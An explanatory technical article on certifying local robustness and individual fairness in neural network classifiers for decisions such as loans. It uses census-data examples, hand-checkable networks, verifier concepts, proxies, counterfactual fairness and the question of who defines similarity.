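# Robustness and individual fairness as certifiable properties of neural networks used in decision-making

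## What kind of decision-making network is being checked, and what does a proof add to a test?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to past examples. Businesses and governments use neural networks and other kinds of machine learning to help decide on loans, hiring and school admission. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes these uses and cites evidence that the resulting decisions can discriminate by race or gender.

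Developers usually check a network by running it on examples. Neural network verification aims at something stronger, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct. Nobody can prove a neural network fully correct in this way, because nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or pick the right applicant. But people can define some single properties mathematically and try to prove those. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that breaks it. A certificate is the record of a successful proof, and it holds for one network, one property and one set of inputs.

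Two properties matter most when the inputs describe people. Local robustness means that small changes to a person's record do not change the decision. Individual fairness means that similar people get the same, or nearly the same, decision. In its strictest common form, changing only a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age never changes the outcome. Group fairness instead compares rates across groups, such as the shares of women and men a lender approves. Equal amounts of discrimination in two groups can cancel out in these rates, so *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks pairs of individuals.

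### The classifier

A classifier turns a record into a score and the score into a decision, such as approve or refuse. Most classifiers in this research are small feed-forward networks, which take the record as a list of numbers and pass it through a series of layers in one direction.

Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called its bias. It then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If **z** stands for the numbers leaving the previous layer, **W** for the layer's weights and **b** for its biases, the layer computes ReLU(**Wz** + **b**). The last neuron gives the score, usually without a ReLU. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) sets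 the threshold at zero, so a score of zero or more means the positive class and a lower score means the negative class. Many networks instead convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function and set the threshold at one half, which gives the same classification.

Ma and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs: x₁, a sensitive attribute on a scale from 0 to 8, and x₂, an ordinary feature. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron follow:

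- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)
- score = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

In this example, the positive class means approval. For a person with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, both hidden neurons have the value 4 and the score is 0.2, so the network approves. If only the sensitive attribute, x₁, changes from 4 to 8, both hidden neurons have the value 8 and the score falls to −0.6, so the network refuses.

Working classifiers of this type are slightly larger. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks, many of them from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code. Twelve of these networks predict income from census data, and each has between 10 and 221 neurons.

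### The census data

Those twelve networks were trained on *Adult* (1996), a dataset from the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It has 48,842 records, each with 14 features and a label for whether the person's income was above $50,000 a year. According to UCI, Barry Becker extracted the records from the "1994 Census database", keeping people over 16 who had some income and some working hours. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) later traced them more precisely to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a Census Bureau household survey.

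The table shows how many values each feature can take, based on the ranges and category counts in Le Quy and colleagues' survey. The first record from the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, appears beside these counts.

| Feature | Possible values | First record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 (17 to 90) | 39 |
| Type of employer | 7 | State government |
| Education | 16 | Bachelor's degree |
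| Marital status | 7 | Never married |
| Occupation | 14 | Clerical |
| Relationship in household | 6 | Not in family |
| Race | 5 | White |
| Sex | 2 | Male |
| Capital gain | 100,000 (0 to 99,999) | 2,174 |
| Capital loss | 4,357 (0 to 4,356) | 0 |
| Hours worked per week | 99 (1 to 99) | 40 |
| Native country | 41 | United States |

The two features missing from the table add little about the person. One repeats the education level as a number, and the other is a weight the Census Bureau computed to make its sample representative. The man in the first record earned 50,000 dollars or less.

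Most people in the file were also below the threshold. After Le Quy and colleagues removed the incomplete records, 45,222 remained, with about three people below the threshold for every one above it. A model that gave the lower answer for everybody would be right about 75% of the time. The twelve networks, with accuracies of 79% to 85%, improve on that by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. Researchers usually treat sex, race and age as the sensitive attributes, and 67% of the people in the data are men and 86% are white.

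A network takes numbers as input, so a category such as "clerical" has to become a number. A common method is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own input, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. By the counts in the table, this turns the eight categorical features into 98 inputs. Ding and colleagues use one-hot encoding and also rescale every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which keeps capital gains from outweighing age. Biswas and Rajan describe the census records they use as lists of only 13 numbers, one per attribute.

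The way inputs are encoded affects what a proof covers. If a verifier lets a one-hot input take any value between 0 and 1, it has to account for fractional values, such as 0.4 for "female". If occupations are coded from 1 to 14, occupation 3 counts as closer to 4 than to 12 only because of the order of the list.

Researchers use Adult as a stand-in for data on credit or hiring decisions, treating the label "above 50,000 dollars" as a favourable decision, though no lender or employer makes decisions with it. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset. They also found the threshold an odd choice, because in 1994 about 76% of people in the country earned less than 50,000 dollars, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. Most Black and female records therefore carry the lower label. A simple model they trained was more accurate for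 those two groups than overall, the reverse of the usual pattern. Three other datasets are also common: German Credit (1,000 bank customers rated as good or bad risks), Bank Marketing (45,211 records on whether clients of a Portuguese bank took up a deposit) and COMPAS (7,214 records on whether defendants in the United States reoffended).

### What testing leaves open

A direct way to look for unfairness is to change the sensitive attribute in each test record and see whether the network's decision changes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) includes such a test on census records. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for 96.8% of them. The other 3.2% are discriminatory instances, which are records whose decision changes when a similar record replaces them. A single discriminatory instance is enough to show that the network is not individually fair.

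Even a figure of 100% would not guarantee the result for the next applicant, who is not in the file. Multiplying the numbers in the table gives about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ possible records, and the dataset contains fewer than one in a quadrillion of them. A computer that scored a billion records a second would need about 2,700 years to score the rest. Many of these records describe nobody who exists, but no short list separates them from the ones that describe real people.

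The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same argument about ordinary programs in *Structured programming*: there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testing can reveal bugs but never rule them out. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception. If the set of inputs is finite and someone tries them all, the test is a proof. This can be practical for census records. Without capital gains and losses, about 198 billion combinations remain, and the same computer would finish them in under four minutes. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical when features take many values, or when the property concerns pairs of people who may differ slightly in several features at once. It is impossible even in principle if the inputs can be any real numbers in a range, as verifiers commonly assume.

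*Concolic testing* runs a program on actual inputs and uses logical constraints from each run to choose the next input, so it finds violations that random sampling would miss. But *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that a search that ends without finding a discriminatory pair does not automatically prove fairness.

### The form of a proof and its three verdicts

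A verifier needs an exact claim to work on. The standard form is "if the input satisfies this, then the output satisfies that". The first half is the precondition and the second the postcondition. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

**x** ∈ 𝒳 ⇒ f(**x**) ∈ 𝒴,

where f is the network, 𝒳 is the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, and 𝒴 is the set of acceptable outputs. For robustness, 𝒳 contains the records close to one person's record, and 𝒴 contains the scores that lead to that person's decision. Fairness over all applicants takes a slightly richer form, with a precondition on two records and a postcondition that compares two decisions. Preconditions can also be narrow on purpose. Biswas and Rajan give the example of a developer who wants to know whether a network treats applicants fairly if they work in sales, have at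 least a high-school education, and work more than 50 hours a week.

The small example network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. When x₂ is 0, both hidden neurons equal x₁, and the score is 1 − 0.2x₁. To prove that the network approves for every x₁ from 0 to 4, we only need to check the lowest score in that range. The score falls as x₁ rises, so the lowest score is 0.2, at x₁ = 4. This proves the claim for every number between 0 and 4, including those nobody has tested.

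If the range extends to 8, the claim is false. The input x₁ = 8 is a counterexample because it satisfies the precondition but leads to a refusal. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input.

The remaining verdict is "undecided". Suppose a verifier works with approximations and can prove only that the score on the first range, 0 to 4, lies between −0.1 and 1. Part of that interval is below the threshold, so the verifier cannot prove that the network always approves, but it also hasn't found anyone whom the network refuses. An undecided verdict is not evidence of fairness or unfairness.

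The output of these tools can confuse newcomers because many of them look for a counterexample, so the result that sounds like success means the network failed the check. Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's verifier, returns "SAT" (satisfiable) when it finds a discriminatory pair and "UNSAT" when it has proved that none exists.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Definitions of completeness vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it proves every true property, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. For example, a program that answered "undecided" to everything would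 be sound but would never prove anything.

A certificate must be sound, and the scoring rule of the field's annual competition reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

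Completeness is easier to give up than soundness. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, divide verifiers into precise ones, which encode the network exactly and are typically both sound and complete, and approximate ones, which are generally sound and faster but fail to prove some true properties. Even a complete method is guaranteed to reach a verdict only if it has enough time. Biswas and Rajan ran a general-purpose solver on their 25 networks without simplifying them first, and with a 30-hour limit it reached a verdict on only one.

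## What do local robustness and individual fairness require, stated exactly?

Both properties require that if two records are close in a stated sense, then the network treats them alike. Verifiers work with this if-then form. The definitions differ in which records they compare, how they measure closeness, and whether "alike" refers to the decision or the score behind it.

In the formulas below, **x** is a record, f(**x**) is its score, and c(**x**) is its decision, which is approval if the score is zero or more. Each record has two parts, **x** = (**n**, **s**), where **s** holds the sensitive attributes and **n** holds all other features. The sign ∀ means "for every".

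### Local robustness

Local robustness concerns one person's record, **x**₀. A network is locally robust at **x**₀ with radius ε if

∀**x**: ‖**x** − **x**₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(**x**) = c(**x**₀).

In words, every record within distance ε of **x**₀ gets the same decision as **x**₀. The double bars stand for a distance, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the usual choices. The Chebyshev distance is the largest change in any feature, the Manhattan distance is the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and the Hamming distance is the number of features that changed. If two features each change by 0.1, these distances are 0.1, 0.2, about 0.14, and 2.

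In records about people, the same radius can allow very different changes from one feature to the next. If every numerical feature in the census data is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a Chebyshev radius of 0.05 lets age change by more than three and a half years, weekly hours by almost five, and capital gains by 5,000 dollars, all at once. Categories need separate treatment. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) sets the distance between two categories to 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so any tolerance below 1 requires them to match.

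The definition makes no reference to the right answer. A network that wrongly refuses someone, and also refuses everyone with a similar record, is robust at that record. Nor does robustness at one record tell anyone about the next applicant. Global robustness removes the fixed record and makes the same demand of every pair:

∀**x**, **x**′: ‖**x** − **x**′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(**x**) = c(**x**′).

### Dwork and colleagues' condition

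Most formal work on individual fairness goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They considered classifiers that may use chance, so that M(**x**) is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. Their condition is that, for every pair of people,

D(M(**x**), M(**x**′)) ≤ d(**x**, **x**′).

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how differently the classifier treats them. One option for D is the statistical distance, which is the difference between the two people's chances of approval when the classifier either approves or refuses. If d is 0.1 for two applicants and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

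The condition is much stricter for a deterministic classifier. Each person's probability of approval is then 0 or 1, so any two people who receive different decisions are at a distance of 1 in treatment and must be at least 1 apart as people. When treatment is compared using the statistical distance, Dwork and colleagues suggest scaling the distance between people so that very dissimilar people are roughly 1 apart. A lender who approves everyone above a fixed cut-off will break the condition for applicants just above and just below it.

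Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Even an agreed metric leaves decision-makers a lot of freedom. If it measures creditworthiness, one advertiser can use it to look for people with good credit and another to look for people with poor credit. The condition also doesn't require decisions to be useful, because a classifier that gives everybody the same chance of each outcome always satisfies it.

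### Versions that a verifier can check

A verifier needs a formula for who counts as similar. The simplest choice is to count two people as similar only if they are identical in everything except sensitive attributes. This gives attribute-flip fairness:

∀**n**, **s**, **s**′: c(**n**, **s**) = c(**n**, **s**′).

Biswas and Rajan define a network as individually fair if no two records in the domain agree on every non-sensitive attribute, differ in at least one sensitive attribute, and get different decisions. When there are several sensitive attributes, this definition covers more pairs than the formula given by Athavale and colleagues, which covers only pairs that differ in all of them. If the data had two sexes and two races, their formula would compare a white woman with a Black man but never with a white man. Their fairness checks use one sensitive attribute at a time, so the difference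 has no effect there.

The formula above is global. The local version replaces "every **n**" with one person's record and requires that this person would get the same decision with any other sex or race. *Correct-By-Construction* defines both versions and notes that global fairness implies local fairness for each individual, but fairness for some individuals does not imply global fairness.

Relaxed fairness also compares people who are only nearly alike. It gives each non-sensitive feature i its own tolerance εᵢ:

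∀**x**, **x**′: |nᵢ − nᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ for every i, and **s** ≠ **s**′ ⇒ c(**x**) = c(**x**′).

In Biswas and Rajan's example, the tolerance on age is five years, so a woman of 40 and an otherwise identical man of 44 must get the same decision. A network that satisfies relaxed fairness also satisfies attribute-flip fairness, because a difference of zero is within any tolerance, but the reverse does not hold.

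*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) had already described a more general scheme, which sorts the features into groups and gives each group a threshold from zero to infinity. Setting the threshold to infinity for sensitive attributes and to zero for all other features gives attribute-flip fairness. Using the same finite threshold for all features gives the Chebyshev distance common in robustness research. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses the same idea and mentions another setting, in which categorical features must match and all numerical features share one tolerance.

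All the versions so far require identical decisions. The epsilon-delta form limits the change in score instead:

∀**x**, **x**′: d(**x**, **x**′) ≤ ε ⇒ |f(**x**) − f(**x**′)| ≤ δ.

John and colleagues brought this form into verification, and *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues) applied it to neural networks. The rule applies to two people only if they are within ε of each other, and their scores may then differ by at most δ. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) swaps the two letters, so comparing results requires checking which letter means what. It also gives a local version, which fixes one of the two people.

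Benussi and colleagues compute the largest change in score between any similar pair and compare it with the permitted δ. Their distance can give sensitive features zero weight or account for how other features correlate with them. Their score is the class probability after the sigmoid, so the effect of a change in the raw score depends on where it starts. A rise from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but a rise from 5 to 6 moves it only from 0.993 to 0.998. A bound on differences in probability therefore has to include the sigmoid, although a robustness check can ignore it because it never carries a score across the threshold. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) sets the permitted difference at 0.05.

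### An example to check by hand

Consider a network with three inputs. Education, x₁, and weekly hours, x₂, can each be any number from 0 to 1, and the sensitive attribute, s, is 0 or 1. The score is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2s) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2s) − 0.6.

The expressions inside the brackets are never negative on this domain, so both ReLUs leave them unchanged. The x₂ and 0.2s terms then cancel, leaving a score of x₁ − 0.6. The network approves everyone whose education is at least 0.6. The sensitive attribute changes the values of both hidden neurons but does not affect the score.

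| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-flip fairness, global | Holds | The score does not depend on s |
| Local robustness at (0.7, 0.5), Chebyshev radius 0.1 | Holds | Education stays at 0.6 or above |
| Global robustness, Chebyshev radius 0.02 | Fails | Education 0.61 against 0.59, same s |
| Relaxed fairness, tolerance 0.02 on x₁ and x₂ | Fails | Education 0.61 with s = 0 against 0.59 with s = 1 |
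| Epsilon-delta fairness, ε = δ = 0.02, distance ignoring s | Holds | The score changes by exactly as much as education |

A counterexample to relaxed fairness is not by itself evidence that a network discriminates. The applicant with an education level of 0.61 has a score of 0.01 and is approved, while the applicant with 0.59 has a score of −0.01 and is refused. They also differ in the sensitive attribute s, so the pair counts as a violation. But s played no part in the decisions, and two applicants with these education levels and the same s would get the same two decisions. Testing for discrimination requires changing only s in each record and checking whether the decision changes.

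Whether the network satisfies a property also depends on the domain. Suppose a data-entry error gives someone hours of −0.5 and education of 0.95. With s = 0, the neurons have the values 0.45 and 0, the score is −0.15, and the network refuses. With s = 1, they have the values 0.65 and 0, the score is 0.05, and the network approves. The network has attribute-flip fairness for hours from 0 to 1, the range the proof covers, but not if the domain includes impossible values such as −0.5. Biswas and Rajan take the limits for each feature from the training data.

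### One fixed record or every pair

Pham and Sun's precondition for robustness fixes one record and lets the other vary, while their precondition for fairness lets both vary. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, identify this as the essential difference between local and global properties.

A counterexample to local robustness is a single record, since the record it is compared with is already fixed, whereas a counterexample to global fairness is a pair of records. Khedr and Shoukry stress that global fairness cannot be judged one input at a time, because a refusal counts as unfair only when compared with an approval of someone similar. Computer scientists call such properties of pairs or larger sets hyperproperties. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifying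 individual fairness as a search for two similar people with different outcomes. This search has twice as many variables as a search around one fixed record.

For verification, the distinction between local and global properties matters more than the one between robustness and fairness. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes global robustness as global fairness with an empty list of sensitive attributes.

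Still, neither local robustness nor attribute-flip fairness implies the other. The example network has attribute-flip fairness, but it is not robust at a radius of 0.05 for an applicant with education of 0.61. We get the opposite case if we change one weight so that the second hidden neuron ignores s. The score becomes x₁ + 0.2s − 0.6, so an applicant with education of 0.45 and s = 0 scores −0.15. Within a radius of 0.1, education can rise to at most 0.55 and s cannot change, so the network refuses every record in range and is robust there. Yet if s changes to 1, the score becomes 0.05 and the network approves. A radius of 1 would include that change, but it would also let education and hours take any value.

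A different distance solves this problem for one person at a time. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give the sensitive features a weight of zero, so that people who differ only in those features are at distance zero from each other. Local fairness then has the same form as local robustness:

∀**x**: ‖**n** − **n**₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(**x**) = c(**x**₀).

To find the largest ε for which this holds, they fix the sensitive features at one combination of values and measure the robustness radius in the remaining features. They repeat this for each combination and keep the smallest radius. For the census data, two sexes and five races would require 10 measurements, and including the 74 ages would require 740.

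The smallest radius establishes local fairness only if the person gets the same decision under every combination to begin with. In the altered network, a person with education of 0.45 is 0.15 from the cut-off when s = 0 and 0.05 from it when s = 1, so the smallest radius is 0.05. But the network refuses this person in one case and approves them in the other, so local fairness fails even at a radius of zero. In the original network, the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) is approved for both values of s and the radius is 0.1 both times, so the result is sound.

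Applying the same method to every applicant in a file cannot establish global fairness, because the results would cover only the people in that file. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* concludes that verification methods for local robustness are not enough to certify individual fairness.

### Why a decision has to flip somewhere

Any network that approves at least one person and refuses at least one other has a pair of records like the one at 0.61 and 0.59, provided the features can be any real numbers in a range. We can divide the straight line between an approved record and a refused one into steps no longer than ε. Because the decision differs at the two ends of the line, it must change across at least one step. The two records on either side of that step are within ε of each other but get different decisions, which violates global robustness.

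The argument holds for every ε above zero. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a classifier on real-valued features can be globally robust only if it gives everybody the same decision.

Relaxed fairness has the same consequence, even though it compares only people who differ in a sensitive attribute. Suppose two men's features differ by no more than the tolerances, and a woman is identical to one of them apart from her sex. Relaxed fairness requires her to get the same decision as each man, so the two men must get the same decision as each other. The earlier argument about small steps then applies. With a tolerance of five years on age, for example, the decision must be the same at 20 and 25, at 25 and 30, and so on. A network that satisfied this for all applicants could not let age affect the decision at all.

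However, no sequence of permitted steps changes a feature with zero tolerance. Athavale and colleagues make this point about the verifiers of Biswas and Rajan and of Khedr and Shoukry, which compare people only if their categorical features match. Under such a rule, the decision may differ between occupations but may never change because of a numerical feature alone. Athavale and colleagues consider this a strong limitation.

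Whole-number features behave in the same way if the tolerance is smaller than one step. The census data has 16 levels of education, which are about 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the example network accepted only those levels, no two different levels would be within the tolerance of 0.02, and the violation would disappear. At a tolerance of 0.07, neighbouring levels would count as similar and the violation would return. Attribute-flip fairness avoids this problem because it never compares two people with different education.

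Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single feature and a cut-off at about 0.6946. The training example nearest the cut-off is at 0.7, so testing only the training data would show the classifier to be robust for every radius below 0.0054, but at the cut-off itself it is not robust for any radius.

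A local certificate covers only the inputs near one applicant. The proof for the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) remains true whatever happens to applicants near 0.6, although nobody can infer robustness everywhere from a sample of records. A decision boundary is not a defect in itself, because any rule that approves some people and refuses others must have one.

### Global claims that a useful network can meet

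Researchers who want a guarantee for all applicants have responded by weakening what they ask for. Athavale and colleagues leave out inputs on which the network is unsure. They define its confidence, conf(**x**), as the highest probability it gives to any class, and they choose a threshold κ:

∀**x**, **x**′: **x** and **x**′ are close, and conf(**x**) > κ ⇒ c(**x**) = c(**x**′).

Only one of the two records needs high confidence, so a high-confidence approval cannot have even a low-confidence refusal next to it. If a sigmoid turns the example network's score into a probability, everyone within 0.02 of the cut-off has a confidence of at most 0.505, so a confidence threshold of 0.51 removes every violation at a tolerance of 0.02.

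No applicant to this network can have a confidence above about 0.65, so if the threshold κ were set at 0.7, the property would hold without protecting anybody. At any threshold, the borderline cases are the ones without a guarantee. Athavale and colleagues also describe earlier work that adds an extra output for such inputs, so that the classifier can abstain when its two highest probabilities are close.

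Another option is to keep the strict definition and measure how much of the domain satisfies it. Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into partitions, one for each combination of categorical values, and report the percentage of partitions without a counterexample. This percentage depends heavily on how they divide the domain. At a tolerance of 0.02, the example network would score 0%, because every partition includes people just above and just below the cut-off. Measured by volume, 96% of its domain is free of counterexamples, because only inputs with education from 0.58 to 0.62 are close enough to the cut-off to be part of one. Neither figure is a share of actual applicants, who may be concentrated near the cut-off or far from it.

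Fukuda and colleagues, like Benussi and colleagues, bound differences in scores instead of constraining labels. Their definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within δ of each other. A useful network can satisfy this because a ReLU network's score has no jumps. On a bounded domain some δ always works, but it may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. In the example network, δ can be as small as ε.

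A bound on scores also comes close to what Dwork and colleagues first proposed. If the lender approves each applicant at random, with the score as the probability, then applicants with similar scores are treated similarly. If the lender uses a fixed cut-off, it may treat them differently. Two applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfy the bound for a δ of 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5 only one of them gets the loan.

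## Would it be enough to delete the sensitive attribute?

For attribute-flip fairness it would, and the proof takes one line. If a network never reads **s**, its decision depends only on **n**, so

c(**n**, **s**) = c(**n**) = c(**n**, **s**′) for every **n**, **s** and **s**′.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call deleting the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness" in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Anyone with the list of inputs can confirm, without a verifier, that the attribute has been removed.

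A proof is worth having when the network takes the sensitive attribute as an input, and developers may have reasons to include it. Including it can make predictions more accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year law school grades from a survey of 21,790 students, and their model had a root-mean-square error of 0.873 with race and sex among its inputs and 0.894 without them. The attribute can also change what other features mean. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the most talented students in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority.

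Deleting the sensitive attribute does not guarantee relaxed fairness. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that counts two people as similar if all their categorical features except race match and each numerical feature differs by at most α. Even if the network never reads race, the rule still requires it to make the same decision for similar people, including those whose numerical features differ by up to α. This requirement is global robustness in the numerical features, and a network with an income cut-off fails it with or without race as an input.

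### Proxies

Deleting the sensitive attribute may not be enough, because the remaining features may carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. A feature that stands in for a deleted one is called a proxy.

A network with a correct fairness certificate can still discriminate through a proxy, as a small example shows. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a bank whose clerks were more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and that each once paid a day late, which the clerks recorded only for women. If u is the number of seriously late payments and s is 1 for women and 0 for men, an applicant's file shows x = u + s late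 payments. The bank deletes sex from the data and uses a network that computes the score 1 − x and approves people with at most one recorded late payment.

| Seriously late payments | People of each sex | Men's record and decision | Women's record and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0, approve | 1, approve |
| 1 | 30 | 1, approve | 2, refuse |
| 2 | 30 | 2, refuse | 3, refuse |

The network approves 70 men and 40 women, although the two groups paid equally well. It still has attribute-flip fairness for every possible record. The certificate compares a woman and a man who each have two recorded late payments, although the man was the worse payer.

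### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that compares the woman with the man she would have been. A model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(**s**) = y | **n**, **s**) = P(Ŷ(**s**′) = y | **n**, **s**)

for every outcome y and every other value **s**′. Here Ŷ(**s**′) is the prediction for the same person in a world where the sensitive attribute had been **s**′ and had affected the other features accordingly.

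Computing this takes three steps: inferring the person's background factors from the record, changing the attribute, and recalculating every feature that the attribute causes. For a woman with two recorded late payments, the background factor is u = 2 − 1 = 1. If she had been a man, she would have one recorded late payment. The network refuses her but would have approved her as a man, so it is not counterfactually fair.

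Correcting for the clerks' extra entry requires the attribute that the bank deleted. A network with the score 1 − x + s subtracts that entry and approves everyone with at most one seriously late payment. But this network fails the flip test, because changing s from 1 to 0 in a record with x = 2 lowers the score from 0 to −1 and turns an approval into a refusal.

| Score | Attribute-flip fairness | Counterfactual fairness | Men approved | Women approved |
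|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | Holds | Fails | 70 | 40 |
| 1 − x + s | Fails | Holds | 70 | 70 |
| −1 for everyone | Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 |

In this example, only a network that gives everybody the same decision can have both properties. Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a man with no recorded late payments and a woman with one. Attribute-flip fairness requires the same decision for that woman and a man who also has one late payment. Counterfactual fairness then requires the same decision for that man and a woman with two, and so on for higher numbers of late payments.

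Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. A price based on the car's colour alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs removes the problem, because the model can then infer how aggressive the driver is from colour and race together.

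This definition requires a causal model that states how the attribute affects each of the other features. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data and that even experiments cannot settle which is right, so they call such models provisional. The safest option is to use only features that the attribute does not influence. They found no such features in the law school data, because they believed that race and sex affected both test scores and earlier grades. They instead estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable, or used the part of the scores that race and sex did not explain. The errors rose to 0.929 and 0.918 respectively. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that somebody must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

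### Why the flip test often has the same name

Many uses of the term "counterfactual fairness" involve no causal model. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, cite Kusner and colleagues for the definition, but their verifier changes the sensitive attribute and keeps all other features fixed, which is the flip test. The survey *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the causal formula, but its verbal description fits the flip test better.

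The likely reason is practical. A verifier takes a network and a set of inputs, and changing one feature while fixing the rest fits that format. Tumlin and colleagues say they modelled their fairness properties on robustness properties. The causal version also needs equations for how sex or race affects occupation, hours and marital status, which the census file does not contain. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) treats it as obvious that gender influences other features, so it uses causal tools.

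A verifier could check the causal version if someone supplied the equations. In the bank example, it would compare all pairs of records with x − s = x′ − s′ instead of x = x′. The proof would depend on the assumption that the clerks added exactly one entry for each woman.

### Who decides which people are similar?

The bank could also deal with the clerks' bias by changing its similarity rule, so that a woman with two recorded late payments counts as similar to a man with one. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments and mention colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. In Binns's version, a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by 100 points. An applicant from that group with 1,500 points then counts as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600.

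Somebody has to make that judgement, and Ruoss and colleagues assign it to a "data regulator", who writes the rule as a logical formula that people can read. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues complain in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the definition of individual fairness "outsources" the problem of saying which decisions are fair to whoever finds the similarity function.

Several researchers have tried to learn the function from human judgements. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k, which is easier to answer than how far apart two people are. An earlier method by Ilvento also used such questions, but it required faultless answers and a few numerical distances. Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes. Their model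 sets the probability that an expert picks k at

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))),

where d is the true distance. If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks k about 73% of the time. The algorithm looks for the distance that makes the collected answers most probable, and Olson and colleagues prove that its error shrinks as the number of people grows.

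That proof assumes that one true distance exists and that the experts' mistakes are random. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that people's mistakes are often systematic. If most experts share a bias against a group, collecting more answers only measures that bias more precisely. A network with the same bias could then pass a check against the learned distance. Fleisher recommends also checking group rates, which can expose a bias that shows only in the aggregate.

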